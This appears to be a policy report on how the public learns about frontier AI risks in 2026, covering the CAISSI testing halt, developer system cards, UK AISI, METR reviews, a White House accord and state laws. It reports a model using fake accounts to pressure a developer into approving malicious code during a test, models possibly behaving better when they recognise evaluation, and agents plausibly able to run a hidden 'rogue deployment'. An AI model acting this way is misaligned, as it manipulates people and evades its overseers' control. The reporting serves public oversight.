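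The center's reports on Chinese models that summer dealt mainly with general ability, hacking and safeguards. The AI Action Plan had also called for work on propaganda, so the center appears to have fallen behind the president's own policy there. This gap is narrower than the lack of reports on American models. Khanna argued that the ability of Chinese models to manipulate what they tell users "must be a continued area of study".

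The Associated Press mentioned the August questions in its November story but reported no answer to them. Lutnick may have replied privately, but he was under little pressure to reply because a letter from an individual member has no legal force. Committees can subpoena testimony and documents, but the majority party controls that power, and Khanna, Gillibrand and Warner were in the minority. Budd was in the majority but did not write on behalf of a committee.

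A hearing with Raman or Lutnick under oath would be a much stronger tool. Members could ask whether there is a written instruction, which evaluations the center has held back, and whether anyone in the White House has seen draft reports. The officials might decline to discuss classified work, but they could answer all of those questions without revealing a test result. Appropriators could also make part of the center's money depend on an answer.

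### OpenAI's request

Some of the companies whose models the center tests also want it to have more money. By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to the Associated Press. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, spent a week in Washington in June urging Congress to fund more AI testing and to reject proposals that would require developers to get federal approval before a release, according to people familiar with his message cited in The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) organized a letter calling for a larger NIST budget, and AI companies were among the signers.

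One objection is that a company gains if the government tests its models in private, cannot block them and is on good terms with it. OpenAI can then tell customers that federal experts examined its latest model, much as Anthropic did in June, and tell lawmakers that a licensing system is unnecessary because testing already takes place. On this view, Altman's two requests fit together, since a better-funded voluntary tester makes a mandatory one look less urgent.

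OpenAI might be asking out of self-interest, but that doesn't show the request is wrong. Obernolte, Babin and Kratsios also favor more resources for the center, and none of them sells a model. Public money should also make the center less dependent on the companies. With a larger budget, it could write more of its own tests, rent its own computers and pay its experts enough to keep them from leaving for a developer. Charging companies for their tests, much as the Food and Drug Administration collects fees from drug makers, would instead tie the center's income to the firms it examines.

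A bigger budget would not by itself make the center tougher, though, because developers would still choose which models to hand over and when, and the results would still be confidential. A center with ten times the staff could find a serious flaw in an OpenAI model and the public might never hear of it. The objection is strongest against increasing funding without publishing test results, which is roughly what both the House spending bill and Obernolte's act offer.

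OpenAI could answer much of it by supporting a rule that the center publish summaries of its tests on American models, including OpenAI's own, or by agreeing in advance to hand over every major model on a fixed schedule. Either step would require the company to give something up, which asking Congress to spend more on testing does not.

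## What the public can still learn about new models

CAISSI no longer publishes assessments of American models. There is still plenty to read about how dangerous new models are, but most of it comes from the companies that make them or from outsiders who need those companies' permission to see the evidence. Britain's AISI is the main government body still publishing tests of American models.

### Developers' own reports

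Large developers usually publish a "system card" with a new model, reporting the model's test results and the risks they found. The developer's own staff do most of the testing, with full access to the model. The developer pays for the work and decides what to leave out.

Companies can be frank in these cards. Anthropic wrote in its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the two models had the strongest overall hacking abilities of any it had released. Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the hacking tests in the card, including ExploitBench, which CAISSI also uses. A company has some reason to publish results like these, because they also advertise the product.

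Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing goals that their developer did not intend), by automating research, or by helping someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company also disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not covered its contractors' chats for eleven months. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering this, but Anthropic chose when to reveal it, about four months after the gap had ended.

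A company can also miss problems in its own records. Anthropic used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts and found the three break-ins it disclosed in July. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR, the nonprofit evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Preparing for an outside review led Anthropic to the fourth break-in, though it might have found it anyway.

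System cards are also hard to compare, because each developer chooses its own tests and settings. When CAISSI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, it found that both were further behind the best American models than their developers' figures suggested. American developers have the same incentive to choose flattering tests, but the center has not published a similar check of an American developer's model since 2024.

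### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government pays for AISI, and companies voluntarily give it access to their models, in some cases before release. In 2026 the institute published findings on the hacking abilities or behavior of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. These reports are the closest replacement for what the center used to publish.

The institute's work on Mythos 5 shows why a second tester is useful. During a hacking test, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Training might have improved, or the models might have been able to tell that they were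 being evaluated.

If training improved the models, they should also behave better in ordinary use, but they may not if they were only recognizing a test. A reader with only the developer's report would probably not know that this question was open.

AISI is an imperfect substitute, though. It chooses which models to write about and depends on the cooperation of American companies. The White House's secret testing framework might restrict that cooperation. AISI must also withhold some details, such as working attacks and information it received in confidence, and it has no particular obligation to help an American hospital or member of Congress.

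### METR's October review

METR, based in Berkeley, California, is the best-known private evaluator of frontier models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic also lists SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture among its evaluators, and argues that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine.

On 20 October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers Anthropic's August report. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of that report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

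METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to do such harm, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That is much less reassuring, because limited capability offers less protection as models improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A company using the same methods next year could therefore miss a higher risk and again conclude that the risk was low.

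The most important evidence that readers could not check concerned Anthropic's monitoring of its models. Anthropic's internal report contained examples, left out of the public version, that led METR to think this monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers know METR's opinion but cannot see the examples, judge how serious they were, or tell whether Anthropic has since fixed the problem.

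Anthropic's case has eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that unknown misalignment running through all of a model's behavior is very unlikely. Another is that if some kinds of misalignment do exist, something will probably stop them before they cause a catastrophe. Monitoring is one of the main ways to stop them. If it is weaker than it looks, this claim is weaker too, and only people who have read the internal report can estimate by how much.

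Anthropic chose not to redact the review, but that did not help here because the evidence behind one of the review's most worrying points was missing from a different document.

### More access and more redactions

METR got much better access for its next assessment. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free, mostly to analyze data.

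METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

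That reason is plausible. If a company has found a cheaper way to train models, publishing it would speed up everyone else, and people worried about the pace of AI should not want that. The White House's reason is different and has to do with attackers, but in both cases readers have to take the conclusion on trust. In November, a committee of British MPs tried to learn more by asking Anthropic about the redactions. In a reply dated 4 December, the company's head for the UK and Ireland refused to hand over the full version and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026).

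An evaluator with private access can still tell the public something useful about a document it can't share. In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and added that the true speed might plausibly exceed that. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

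In reviewing Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) also found that the company had mistakenly counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside auditing cannot yet replace public evidence. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so auditors have no agreed standard to apply. An accountant can certify a company's books in a page or two because other accountants know which rules the books had to follow. An evaluator of frontier models is closer to a scientist with a new theory, whose data other researchers would normally want to see.

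### The September safety pact

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the people who signed for the companies were:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic
- Sundar Pichai of Google
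- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta
- Greg Brockman of OpenAI
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia
- Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX

Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISSI, is not on the list.

Each company promised to set up "robust internal controls" and to have an "independent external auditor" assess whether they work. It also promised to create a board committee to evaluate the reports of its internal and external auditors. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the standards include protections against AI systems getting into places they should not.

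These are sensible steps, and a board committee that reads a bad audit may well act on it. But press accounts of the terms mention no duty to show the audits to anyone outside the company, so the public might learn that an audit took place without learning its results.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", which in practice means nobody can enforce it in court. He said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that within days he would name someone to oversee it. By 8 November, according to ABC News, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, so there was no announced way to check whether a company such as Meta had hired an auditor.

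The accord suggests that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Anthropic has cited the accord in explaining its work with METR, but METR had already been reviewing the company's risk reports for about a year, so in this case the accord seems to have supported existing work.

### What state law requires

Three states go further than the federal government by requiring some disclosure from the largest developers. The dates below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), except those for the Illinois audits, which come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

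| Law | Main duties | Begins |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | duties similar to those in California and New York | start of 2027 |
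| Illinois, SB 315 | annual independent audit | 2028 |

California's law also requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The largest companies must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. A company may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These requirements are stricter than any the White House has applied to its own testing framework.

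Incident reports are less useful to the public, because companies send them to a state office and California exempts them from its public records law. The office will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027. Officials in New York should learn of serious incidents sooner, because the state's reporting deadline is shorter. A first violation there can cost a company up to $1 million, a small sum for the firms the law covers, which have more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

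The developer also writes the framework that the law then holds it to. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complained that Anthropic had created a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its older safety policy, with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defended the choice as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed, but wanting a stronger law would not stop the company from writing itself an easy framework under the current one.

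None of the three laws gives the public results from government tests. Companies run or commission the tests and write up the findings, while the states collect documents and can punish companies that fail to produce them. The Illinois audits will add an outside check from 2028, but an auditor may confirm that a company followed its procedures without trying to get its model to design a pathogen. Congress could also override many of these state requirements, as Obernolte's draft package would. Mowshowitz wrote that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have preempted significant parts of state law.

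### One model from November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, the day after the Associated Press story about the center. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable is open to the public and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. The danger from Fable therefore depends heavily on how well its safeguards work.

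Suppose the head of security at a hospital wants to know what the new model means for her. She can start with Anthropic's own reporting and then look for anyone who has checked it. Much of the outside evidence concerns earlier models in the same family:

| Her question | What she can find, and from whom | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How well can it hack? | Its predecessors, the 5.1 models, were the best hackers Anthropic had released (Anthropic) | a CAISSI score for 5.2 beside its American rivals |
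| Do the safeguards stop an attacker? | Simple techniques never got past Claude's safeguards in Anthropic's September tests (Fasano and colleagues) | a US government figure for how often testers got past those on 5.2 |
| Might it attack real systems unprompted? | Mythos 5 did so in a British test (XenoSpectrum) | whether better behavior in later tests carries over to real use |
| Could it help make a biological weapon? | Trials of Anthropic's models gave "concerning results", so the company uses strong safeguards (Amodei, quoted by Mowshowitz) | a public test by the center of how much help 5.2 gives |
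| How high is the overall risk from misalignment? | Low for the models of July 2026, in METR's best guess (Jurkovic and colleagues) | the withheld examples about monitoring, and a judgment that covers 5.2 |

People who run computer systems can learn enough to take the model seriously without a government report. Models in its family are very good at hacking, and an earlier one attacked real people's work without being told to, so they have reason to patch their systems quickly.

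It is much harder for her to decide whether Fable 5.2 is safer than a competitor. If she looked up GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released about a week later, she would find AISI's September results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. But those results compare GPT-6 Astra with previous OpenAI models, so she could not learn from them whether Claude did better or worse in the same simulations.

Evidence about biological risk is the most limited. Amodei's remark that trials gave concerning results is alarming, especially because he has a commercial interest in reassuring people. But he gave no number, comparison group or particular model. Some of that vagueness may be justified, but a tester could still publish how much a model improves people's performance on a harmless stand-in task.

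Another problem is that a careful outside review of one model can easily appear after the next model has gone on sale. METR's October review covered models from July and came out about three weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

### What a government tester can add

A government tester can know things that a nonprofit cannot. Intelligence agencies may know which techniques a foreign service already uses, which weaknesses in the power grid remain unfixed, or where a past weapons program got stuck. If a model can complete the step where earlier programs failed, that matters far more than a high score on a biology exam. CAISSI works with agencies that hold such secrets, and it could publish a conclusion that took them into account without publishing the secrets themselves.

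Comparison across companies is less distinctive because METR has already attempted it. Its first Frontier Risk Report examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run on their own without people knowing. METR also wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence it used in public, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

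AISI can also compare companies, as it has in its hacking tests. CAISSI's advantage is that its agreements also cover Microsoft and xAI, which were not part of METR's exercise. But CAISSI needs the companies' goodwill, as METR does, so a government tester is not automatically freer to publish than a private one.

The center's public reports on American models supplied only part of this. Its 2024 reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, written with the British institute, compared each model with rivals from other companies on biological, hacking and software tasks. Readers could learn roughly how a new model compared with its rivals, before or soon after its release, from a source that didn't sell models. But the center's hacking tests used publicly available challenges, and neither report gave any sign of drawing on classified knowledge.

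The GLM-5.2 report of July 2026 included the center's own hacking scores for American models, but only for comparison with a Chinese one. The center has not yet published an assessment of an American model that uses information only a government has. The halt therefore did not take such assessments away from the public, but it made future ones less likely.
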